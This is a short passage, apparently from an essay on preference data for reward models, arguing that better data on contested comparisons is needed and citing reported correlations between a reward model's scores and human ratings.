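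All four approaches use votes or verbal grades, not probabilities that raters stated and had a reason to get right. Better data on close calls would be valuable because existing models handle them badly. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the correlation between one large reward model's scores and human preference ratings was 0.25 across 500 comparisons, but 0.11 on the 65% that people disagreed about most. Some of that drop is a statistical effect of removing the clear cases, which leaves less variation to predict.
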